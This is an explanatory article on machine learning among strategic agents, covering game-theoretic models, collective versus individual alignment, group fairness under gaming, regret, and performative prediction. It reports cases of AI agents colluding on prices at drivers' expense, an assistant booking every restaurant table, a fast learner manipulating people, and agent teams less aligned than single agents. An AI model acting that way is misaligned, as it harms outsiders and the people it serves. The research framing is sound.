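# Machine Learning Among Strategic Agents: Consequences for Alignment and Fairness

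## What changes when a learning system acts among others

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program works out its own rule for a task, from examples or by trial and error. Banks use it to score loan applications, retailers to set prices, and AI companies to train assistants that answer questions and run errands online. These programs usually operate among people, firms and other programs that make their own decisions. Applicants tidy up their finances before they apply, competing retailers change their own prices, and another person's assistant tries to book the same restaurant table. A *strategic agent* is a person, firm or program that chooses its actions based on what others do and how they will respond. Research on machine learning among strategic agents studies learning systems in these settings. It borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematics of decisions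 whose results depend on other people's decisions.

Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it want, and fair if its decisions do not put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. Engineers mostly check both properties on one system at a time, against data collected beforehand. A system can pass that check and still have quite different effects once others have had time to respond to it.

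### Isolated learners and responsive surroundings

In the simplest kind of training, an engineer has a fixed set of examples, say past loans marked repaid or unpaid, and one objective, such as making the fewest wrong predictions. The program adjusts its internal numbers until it scores well, and the engineer then tests it on examples held back from training. The data do not change in response to the program's improvement.

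Systems that act over time need a richer model, usually a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* π is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. In this model, P and R stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts, which is a reasonable assumption for a robot finding its way round an empty warehouse.

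Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI research applies this description to settings full of people. They say this rests on three assumptions: the environment does not depend on the policy; the data after deployment resemble the training data; and other agents are part of the environment, so the system may predict them but need not treat them as players. In use, people, organisations and other programs observe the policy and adapt to it, so the transition probabilities come to depend on it: P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a). The right model is then a *Markov game*, in which several players, each with their own policy, jointly affect how the state changes.

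When employers use software to screen job applications, candidates rewrite their CVs to suit it, recruiters adjust their criteria, and personnel departments revise their procedures. After a year, the CVs it screens may differ from those it was trained on, partly because of its own use. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and call unilateral optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a regularity in old data, the more reason others have to break that regularity. The argument in their position paper is most convincing where others can easily respond to the system. It is less convincing in radiology, since a bone heals the same way whether or not a program reads the X-ray. Even there, they describe how the problem could return. Junior radiologists who train on AI annotations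 pick up the AI's way of reading an image, senior ones lose skill through disuse and catch fewer of the errors that the AI also misses, and the AI keeps learning from doctors who confirm its suggestions. They still expect isolated methods to keep working in narrow domains.

Economists have studied people who respond to incentives for much longer than machine learning researchers have, but their classical models assume that the environment is known and the players are fully rational. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) contrasts these assumptions with those of classical machine learning, which takes the data as given from outside. Neither set of assumptions fits an insurer that sets premiums with a learning system. Its premiums and deductibles affect which risks customers run and what they report, and the insurer and its customers are still learning how the other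 will act.

### One game, and the terms it explains

An agent may act for itself or for someone else. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the word *principal* for the person, group or organisation an agent acts for. A *game*, in the technical sense, lists the players, the strategies open to each, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that player.

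The best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, dates to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. In the story, the police hold two suspects separately. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the following numbers, with A's payoff first in each cell.

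| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's *best response* in both cases, meaning the action that gives A the most given what B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

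A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. Clifton gives a slightly wider formal test, which also includes games where defecting is better against only one of the other side's choices. In the table, the payoffs are R = −1 for mutual cooperation, P = −2 for mutual defection, T = 0 for defecting alone and S = −3 for cooperating alone. The test requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, all of which hold here, the last because −2 > −3. It also requires at least one temptation to defect, so either greed (T − R) or fear (P − S) must be positive. In the prisoner's dilemma both equal 1, so an agent gains the same amount by defecting whether or not it expects the other side to cooperate.

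Reinforcement learning leads to the same outcome if each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. Suppose B cooperates with probability p. Cooperating then earns A an average of −p − 3(1 − p), or −3 + 2p, and defecting earns −2(1 − p), or −2 + 2p. Defecting earns exactly 1 more for every value of p, so trial and error pushes A towards it, and B likewise. Two learners that start by choosing with a coin toss average −1.5 each, but they end up at −2, even though each adjustment improved the learner's own expected reward given the other's behaviour at the time. Learners that take account of each other's learning can avoid this outcome.

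The suspects choose at the same time. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits first and the others respond to what they see, as when a bank publishes its lending criteria and applicants respond to them. Going first does not help a suspect who can commit only to a single action. If A commits to silence, B testifies and A gets −3, so A does better to commit to testifying, and each again gets −2. If A could instead commit to a rule of doing whatever B does, B would be choosing between −1 and −2 and would stay silent. The outcome depends as much on what a player can commit to, and whether the other side can see the commitment, as on the payoffs.

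Clifton warns that many real interactions do not fit in a table this small. The parties have private information, negotiate for months, and may not reason the way game theory assumes. The prisoner's dilemma is useful as a minimal case because so few factors could explain its result.

### What individual alignment leaves open

If two software agents play this game for two principals, and each agent's preferences exactly match its principal's, the table also shows the principals' payoffs. Both agents understand their instructions, follow them and make no mistakes. They still end at (−2, −2), though both principals would prefer (−1, −1).

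*Individual alignment* is how well one agent, judged alone, does what its principal or its published specification asks. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, split this into two measurable parts. The first, which they call alignment, using the word more narrowly than here, compares preferences. They put the principal's payoffs û and the agent's payoffs u on a common scale, measure the distance m between them, and define alignment as 1 − ½m(û − u). This is 1 when the two rank all prospects identically and 0 when their preferences are opposite. The second part is capability, the share the agent secures of the range between the worst and best payoffs it could get, given what the others do. If a passenger prefers the coast road, a self-driving car has an alignment fault if it chooses the motorway instead, and a capability fault if it aims for the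 coast road but cannot work out how to reach it.

Both agents in the prisoner's dilemma score 1, the maximum, on both alignment and capability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent has perfect scores and the game has a single Nash equilibrium, the principals' loss, measured against the best average payoff they could have had, can be arbitrarily large. The table partly shows why, since multiplying every payoff by a thousand makes the loss a thousand times larger without changing the best responses.

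Even a properly aligned agent would defect here, although both principals prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because it controls only its own move. If it cooperates while the other agent defects, its principal gets −3, and if the other cooperates, its principal still does best when it defects. Aligned agents would cooperate if the principals cared about each other. If each principal values the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth −2 to both, a single defection −3 and mutual defection −4, so cooperating is the best response whatever the other side does. But this is a different game because the principals' wishes have changed, and obeying the original wishes more faithfully would not have led the agents to cooperate.

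Some of the disagreement comes from the word "alignment". Hammond and colleagues use it in what they call a thin sense, to mean acting according to the principal's values and preferences, and note that other writers use a thick sense, in which the system's actions must also be good. Trivedi and colleagues maintain that a system can perfectly match its specification, including the specified values, and still make things worse among other adaptive systems. One of their examples is recommendation software that maximises engagement and polarises its users, but its objective was arguably wrong from the start. Pricing programs that each pursue ordinary profit and together arrive at high prices are a better example, because profit is what a shop's owner normally asks for.

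The table has no entry for third parties. In Tucker's story, the suspects' cooperation is bad for the police and the victim of the crime. If the two players are instead petrol stations and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, drivers would much prefer both to defect. Whether (−1, −1) is the good outcome therefore depends on how it affects others. Some specifications instruct agents to consider outsiders, but this may not help when each agent adds only a little to the harm. For example, one assistant that holds two restaurant tables for an evening does little harm, but a thousand assistants doing the same leave the restaurants empty.

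All this shows that faithful agents can do badly together, but not how often they do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found teams of AI agents behaving worse than single agents. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies do not establish that the team members were perfectly aligned to begin with.

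### Group fairness

Fairness can also be tested in isolation. *Group fairness* compares how a decision rule treats groups of people, such as women and men. There are several ways to make this comparison, and the example of a made-up lender with two groups of applicants shows how they differ.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, and get the loan | 48 | 24 |
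| Would default, and get the loan | 4 | 7 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group that truly has the predicted property, is 60% in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2.

*Demographic parity* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. The lender approves 52% of Group 1 and 31% of Group 2, so it fails. *Equal error rates* requires the lender to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The lender passes, because in each group it turns away 20% of the people who would repay (12 of 60 and 6 of 30) and approves 10% of those who would default (4 of 40 and 7 of 70). *Predictive parity* requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. The lender fails, because about 92% repay in Group 1 (48 of 52) and about 77% in Group 2 (24 of 31). The three definitions express different ideas of equal treatment, and no lender can satisfy all of them at once when the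 groups' base rates differ.

These figures all come from a fixed set of applications. Suppose that ten of the would-be defaulters in Group 1 learn which entries on the form raise a score and change them without becoming more able to repay. The lender now approves 14 of the 40, or 35%, against 10% in Group 2. Its error rates are no longer equal, although the rule hasn't changed. If the ten had instead become able to repay, the base rate would have changed. Raising a score without becoming more able to repay is called *gaming*, while becoming more able to repay is called *improvement*. An audit of the old applications can't detect either.

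People encounter many decision systems. Hammond and colleagues observe that a small unfairness that is tolerable in one system can add up when several systems independently disadvantage the same people, and that researchers know little about how fairness guarantees combine. Systems designed together might be fairer than any one alone, since one could make up for another's shortfall.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

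Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents were meant to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, if everyone picks the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model already old at the time. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the result is weak evidence of how often it would arise by accident, but it does show that competent drivers can block an ambulance even when they share the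 goal of letting it through.

*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. It covers any outcome for such agents that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else, such as (−2, −2) in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in everyday use, the term doesn't imply hostility. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. Trivedi and colleagues extend the example to several assistants doing this. The restaurants' software overbooks in response, and on a Friday evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

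*Collusion* is cooperation among agents that benefits them and harms someone outside the group. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices automatically. Research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%, at drivers' expense. Pricing software may collude without the secret agreement that people usually associate with collusion, and it is hard to say what it would mean for such a program to intend one.

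Miscoordination, conflict and collusion call for different treatment. Collusion is itself unwanted cooperation, so a training method that makes agents readier to cooperate may reduce conflict but increase collusion. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which greater ability may make worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) identifies examples of all three failures in the results.

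### What an assessor has to find out

Someone who must judge whether a learning system is aligned and fair among others has these questions to answer, in roughly this order.

1. Who are the players, what can each of them do and see, what does each want, and where will they end up if they all keep learning?
2. Is the decision rule still fair after the people it affects have adapted to it?
3. If it is not, can those people really improve, or only look better, and which remedy suits the case?
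4. Did the people whose preferences shaped the model have a reason to misstate them?
5. What other agents did the system learn alongside, and were they learning too?
6. When agents do cooperate, who gets the gains?
7. When a group does badly, does the fault lie in one of its members or in how they interact?
8. How do the agents behave when they compete, or when their instructions conflict?
9. Do they cooperate at the expense of someone outside the group?
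10. If no change to the agents themselves will do, which of the rules they work under should change, and who has the power to change them?

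## Writing down the game and predicting where learning leads

Predicting how a learning system will behave among other agents starts with identifying the players and what each one wants, sees and can change. It also requires knowing whether each player commits before the others respond, and whether it keeps learning while they do. These facts determine which kind of game to analyse.

### From a description to a model

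In spam filtering, for example, the players are an email company and the people who send spam, and both keep learning. The company wants to stop spam without blocking ordinary mail, sees every message, and can change the filter. The spammers want clicks, see how many they get, and can change their wording.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that who commits first depends on how often each side updates. If the company leaves a filter in place for months, spammers have time to craft messages that get past it, so the company leads and the spammers follow. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the filter soon adjusts to each new wording. A sensible spammer then acts as the leader, picking the wording that will do best after the filter has reacted.

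Zrnic and colleagues prove that when two sides update at sufficiently different speeds, learning leads to the *Stackelberg equilibrium* in which the slower side is the leader. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best choice given how the follower will respond. A company that publishes its rule first is therefore the follower if it revises the rule faster than people can react. Ride-sharing drivers have logged off together so that the pricing software would register a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

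*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment with 20 people in which speed had the same effect. Each person played against a machine that adjusted its actions at a set rate. When the machine adapted slowly, typical play was at the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted fastest, play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, which was better for the human. But a fast machine isn't always good for the people facing it. Chasnov's *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024) also reports an experiment in which a fast-learning machine that optimised its whole policy, not just its next action, could manipulate people's behaviour.

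Once the description is complete, it usually points to one of four models.

| What the description finds | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses once, without seeing the others' choices | One-shot game | Firms submit sealed bids for a contract |
| One side commits, and the others see this and respond | Stackelberg game | A lender publishes its criteria |
| The same players meet again and remember | Repeated game | Two shops set prices every week |
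| Actions also change the situation the players face next | Markov game | Delivery robots share a warehouse |

The Markov game is the most general of these. It keeps the states S and discount factor γ of a Markov decision process but has n players. Each player i has its own action set A_i and reward R_i(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) depend on everyone's actions.

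Player i's policy π_i gives the probability of each action in each state. Player i's value from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum of its rewards when all players follow their policies, V_i(s) = E[R_i at time 0 + γR_i at time 1 + γ²R_i at time 2 + …]. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its value by changing only its own policy. A Markov game with only one state is a repeated game.

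A Markov game can also have a leader at each step. In Helou's model of insurance, the insurer first announces a discount for each action the customer might take, and then the customer acts. The discount for the chosen action lowers the insurer's reward and raises the customer's by the same amount. The action also changes the state, for instance how risky the customer is to insure next year.

Choosing the wrong model can reverse a forecast. In a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, both players defect. Suppose instead that they play repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout gives each player a total payoff of −1/(1 − γ). Defecting at once gives 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a total of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ ≥ ½, so mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium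 of the repeated game. Mutual defection can be one too, and the game's description alone does not determine which equilibrium learners will reach.

### Regret and what it guarantees

To forecast where learners end up, theorists need to assume something about how they learn. The most common assumption is that they have little *regret*. Suppose a commuter spends 3,500 minutes driving to work over 100 days, switching between two roads, and would have spent 3,200 minutes by taking the ring road every day. The commuter's regret is 300 minutes, or 3 minutes a day. In general, if a learner plays a_t in round t and the others play b_t, its regret after T rounds is

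Regret(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where u is its payoff. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret, Regret(T)/T, falls towards zero whatever the others do.

Simple methods such as gradient descent achieve this. In gradient descent, a learner repeatedly makes a small change in the direction that would have lowered its latest loss. If each round's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps shrink at the right rate, average regret after T rounds is at most 1.5GD/√T, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and D is the width of the range of choices. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recounts this result. If GD = 1, average regret is at most 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.015 after 10,000.

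The strongest guarantee is for two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a *minimax* strategy, which guarantees the highest average payoff that player can secure against any opponent. If both players have no regret, their average strategies over time approach minimax strategies and together approach a Nash equilibrium. To see why, let v be the payoff that A can guarantee. Some fixed action would have earned A at least v against B's average strategy, so a low-regret A must have earned almost v or more. By the same reasoning, a low-regret B must have held A to little more than v. Neither player could therefore gain much by exploiting the other's average strategy.

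In other games, no-regret learning leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to a single action while the others' behaviour stayed the same. The players' actions may be correlated because they all react to the same history.

This is a weak forecast. Suppose two software assistants must each choose message format X or Y. Each gets 2 if they both choose X, 1 if they both choose Y, and 0 if they differ. Everyone using X is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and so is everyone using Y. Another is for each assistant to choose X independently with probability ⅓, and Y otherwise, which earns each only ⅔ on average. An assessor who knows only that both assistants have no regret can conclude only that their average payoff is between ⅔ and 2.

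Low regret also does not mean that a learner did well. In the prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds 1 to a player's regret, since defecting always earns 1 more. No-regret learners therefore cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, even when the repeated game has a cooperative equilibrium. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that a defection would have provoked. Learning rules that anticipate how others will learn are meant to account for such reactions.

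### Average play can settle while actual play cycles

In *matching pennies*, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

Let x be how far A leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let y be the same for B. A's average payoff is xy and B's is −xy. If each takes a step of size η in the direction that raises its own payoff, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium changes from x² + y² to

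(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance therefore grows with every step. When A leans towards heads, B moves to tails, A follows B to tails, and B goes back to heads. Play circles outwards until the probabilities reach their limits. If the steps shrink at the right rate, both players still have no regret, and their average strategies approach half heads and half tails.

Engineers usually deploy the final policy from training rather than an average of the policies along the way, so a guarantee about averages may not apply to the deployed system. Researchers have therefore turned to *last-iterate convergence*, in which the strategies themselves converge. Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret method that raises the probability of actions that have performed well. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), several versions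 of it lack last-iterate convergence even in zero-sum games.

Small changes to gradient methods can make play converge to equilibrium. In the extra-gradient method, each player takes a trial step, works out which way it would move from there, and then makes that move from its original position. In matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1, so play spirals inwards. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives a method for players who see only their own payoff and the opponent's action. Their distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Most of these results concern two-player zero-sum games, but few of the situations that matter for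 alignment or fairness are zero-sum.

### Equilibria that learners never reach

Outside zero-sum games, a Nash equilibrium may be too hard to find. Every game with finitely many players and actions has one if players may randomise, but computing it is *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Daskalakis notes in the lecture slides *Game Theory & Machine Learning* that a weaker target, the local Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by a small change, is also hard to find. This holds even in two-player zero-sum games when each player's payoff can have several peaks, as it usually does for neural networks. If a powerful computer cannot find an equilibrium in reasonable time, there is little reason to expect a market of learning programs to find one.

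There may also be no equilibrium without randomising. In an example from Daskalakis, two players each pick a number between −1 and 1. One wants the numbers to be as far apart as possible and the other wants them to match. Whatever the second player picks, the first moves to the far end, and the second then follows. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) cites a 2023 proof that there is a game in which no learning dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria.

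Reinforcement learners that ignore each other face another difficulty. To player i in a Markov game, the probability of reaching state s′ after action a_i is an average over what the others might do:

P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and π₋ᵢ for their policies. As the others learn, π₋ᵢ changes, and so does the environment that player i is trying to learn. Suppose that a warehouse robot has found that the left aisle is usually clear. A second robot finds the same and starts using it, and the first robot's stored experience is now wrong. If both switch to the right aisle, the process starts again. The usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume a fixed environment, so they do not apply here, and such learners can cycle indefinitely, as Chasnov notes.

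### When the data respond to the model

Performative prediction is a simpler case, in which one model learns and a population responds. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which people respond by changing their own features.

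Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) for the data that appear after the model is deployed, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a data point z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Most organisations don't know how D depends on θ, so they retrain instead of minimising the performative risk directly. They deploy a model θ_t, collect new data from D(θ_t), fit the best model to those data, deploy it as θ_(t+1), and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no model has a lower performative risk.

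Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data respond. If the model changes by a distance d, the data change by at most εd. The distance between two data sets is roughly how far the points must move on average to turn one into the other.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.
- *Strong convexity*, α, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

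Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < α/β. If two versions of the model differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least α, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/α)d. This is less than d when ε < α/β, so each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together, and repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same model.

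Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise states that convergence is not guaranteed in that case. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable model exists. Such jumps in the outcome are common because organisations often act on a cutoff. A school may offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a pupil gets help.

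### Stable is not the same as best

Suppose a streaming service chooses the amount θ by which to promote a genre. Each unit of promotion brings in revenue z, and promotion costs θ²/2 in total, so the service's loss, the negative of its profit, is −θz + θ²/2. Viewers come to like what they see promoted, so the average of z is 10 + 0.25θ.

Retraining treats the latest average of z as fixed, and the loss is then lowest at θ = z. The next choice is therefore 10 + 0.25θ. Starting from no promotion, the service chooses 10, then 12.5, then about 13.1, and settles at 10/0.75, or about 13.3. This convergence follows from the theorem, because smoothness and strong convexity both equal 1 here and sensitivity is only 0.25.

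To find the best choice, the service must include the viewers' response in the loss:

PR(θ) = −θ(10 + 0.25θ) + θ²/2 = −10θ + 0.25θ².

This is lowest at θ = 20, where the service's profit is 100, compared with about 89 at the stable choice. But the best choice is not stable, because the average of z at θ = 20 is 15. The next retraining would cut promotion to 15, and later ones would bring it back to 13.3.

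Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, because it is the best response to the data as they are. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the organisation commits to it anticipating how the data will change.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between the stable model and the one with the lowest performative risk is at most 2Lε/α, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. If θ can range from 0 to 20, then L = 20 and the bound is 10, while the actual distance is 6.7. The bound is useful when people respond only slightly. When they respond strongly, the stable model can be very bad, and Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which it has the highest performative risk of any model.

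Aiming for the best choice has its own risk, because it depends heavily on estimating the response accurately. As sensitivity in the streaming example rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the stable choice rises only from 11.1 to 16.7, but the best choice rises from 12.5 to 50. A service that chose 50 when the true sensitivity was 0.1 would lose 500, though it could have earned 62.5 by choosing 12.5.

"Best" also means only that the organisation's own loss is lowest. The streaming service earns more at 20 partly because it has changed what viewers like. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether viewers would have agreed to the change, which performative risk does not measure. An assessor should therefore ask how much of a model's advantage comes from predicting people and how much from changing them.

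### Strong responses and many learners

In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that when people respond strongly enough to push εβ/α just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. No retraining method is likely to avoid this difficulty. Their hard cases use the same loss as the streaming example, but with many choices that affect one another. With a single choice and a linear response, one can solve for the stable point directly.

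In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about the cases that arise in practice. He assumes that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the real quality of a video. If the organisation adds a penalty for large predictions, retraining can then converge even when people respond very strongly. Suppose the average of z in the streaming example were 10 + 1.2θ. Plain retraining would give 10, 22, 36.4 and ever larger numbers. With a penalty of 0.25θ², each new choice is (10 + 1.2θ)/1.5, and the choices settle at 33.3.

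Doubling the penalty lowers the settling point to 12.5. In Hardt's basic model, the penalty rescales every prediction by the same factor, so a platform can still rank its videos correctly, but a lender that needs accurate probabilities of repayment would have to correct the predictions first. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that a heavy penalty may remove the meaningful equilibria.

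Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the strength of the response, if it is linear and does not change over time. In the original streaming example, the first three choices were 0, 10 and 12.5. The first change was 10 and the second was 2.5, so the sensitivity is 2.5/10, or 0.25. The service can then calculate the stable choice without further retraining, and because it knows its own loss, it can also calculate the best choice. If viewers' tastes are also changing for other reasons, this ratio no longer measures the response to the model.

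Another way round the difficulty is to use a mixture of models instead of a single one. Farina and Perdomo prove, without assuming anything about how people respond, that if an organisation uses any no-regret method and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, fitting each new model to all the data so far, rather than just the latest, makes the predictions approach ½, which is also the best choice. Their result still holds when people react to the whole history of past models, as listeners do to years of music recommendations.

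The theorem also covers several organisations whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier work required the combined responses to be small. If each organisation has a ratio εβ/α of 0.25, that condition fails once there are 16 of them, because √(16 × 0.25²) = 1. Farina and Perdomo require only that each organisation use a no-regret method, but they prove a weaker guarantee, that no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually appeared. This guarantee does not account for how a different model would have changed the data, just as regret does not account for retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma.

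Organisations sometimes train one shared model without pooling their data, as hospitals may do for privacy. In *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the convergence condition to this case, including when one learning problem is nested inside another. Their condition depends on a weighted average of how strongly each organisation's data respond to the model. One organisation with highly responsive data can therefore prevent convergence if it carries enough weight, even if the data of all the others hardly respond.

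### Data seen only for accepted people

All these results assume that the organisation sees every outcome. But a lender, for example, sees whether people repay only if it has lent to them. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that they can make retraining fail even if nobody responds to the model.

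In their example, every applicant would repay. One in ten has a certain feature, and the model can only adjust the weight on that feature. With complete data, the best weight is zero, because most people who repay lack the feature. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only people who have the feature and sees that all of them repay. Retraining then raises the weight to its maximum. The lender keeps rejecting the 90% of applicants without the feature and cannot tell from its data that they would have repaid.

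Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case in that range. Data on accepted applicants with similar features help narrow the range. If retraining on complete data would converge, the distance between their model and the stable model eventually stays below κ/(1 − εβ/α), where κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round.

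They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on real credit scores, with a penalty for unequal approval rates between Black and white applicants. After 400 rounds, the average width of the range for rejected applicants had fallen to about 0.08. The method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives they tried, including training only on accepted applicants, and nearly matched a lender that could see every outcome.

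However, the lender must know how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. It can't learn this from accepted applicants alone if it uses a strict cutoff. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A real lender could do the same, at the cost of some bad loans, and an assessor should ask whether it has.

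### When theory gives no single forecast

Often the game has several equilibria, or the learning rules are not guaranteed to converge. *Swim till You Sink* proposes forecasting the probability that play ends in each *sink equilibrium*, given a distribution of starting points. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that play does not leave once it enters, and it may be a single point or a cycle. When the starting points include randomised strategies, researchers can estimate these probabilities by simulating many runs. In experiments, the estimates were quite accurate for reasonably large games.

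Suppose that each of the two assistants choosing between message formats shifts gradually towards whichever format has been giving it a higher payoff than its own average, and that each starts with a probability of choosing X drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. About 74% of runs end with both using X, for a payoff of 2 each, and about 26% end with both using Y, for a payoff of 1 each. The average payoff is about 1.74, but no run ends there, and reporting only the average would hide that about a quarter of runs get stuck on the worse format.

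A useful forecast of this kind states

- the learning rule and speed of each player, and how the starting points were chosen;
- the share of runs that end in each outcome, with the payoff to every player and the effect on people outside the game;
- the share of runs that never settle, and the range that they cover;
- how much these figures change if people respond more strongly or start elsewhere.

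The number of runs limits what an assessor can conclude about rare outcomes. If none of 300 independent runs ends badly, the true share of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the simulated game. If real applicants or competitors learn differently, more simulated runs will not reveal the difference, so the assessor needs to check the assumed responses against what people do after a small deployment.

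## Checking a decision rule for fairness after people adapt

To check whether a rule is still fair after people adapt, an assessor needs to know who changes their features and how much doing so burdens them. Models of strategic classification include both.

### How people respond to a published rule

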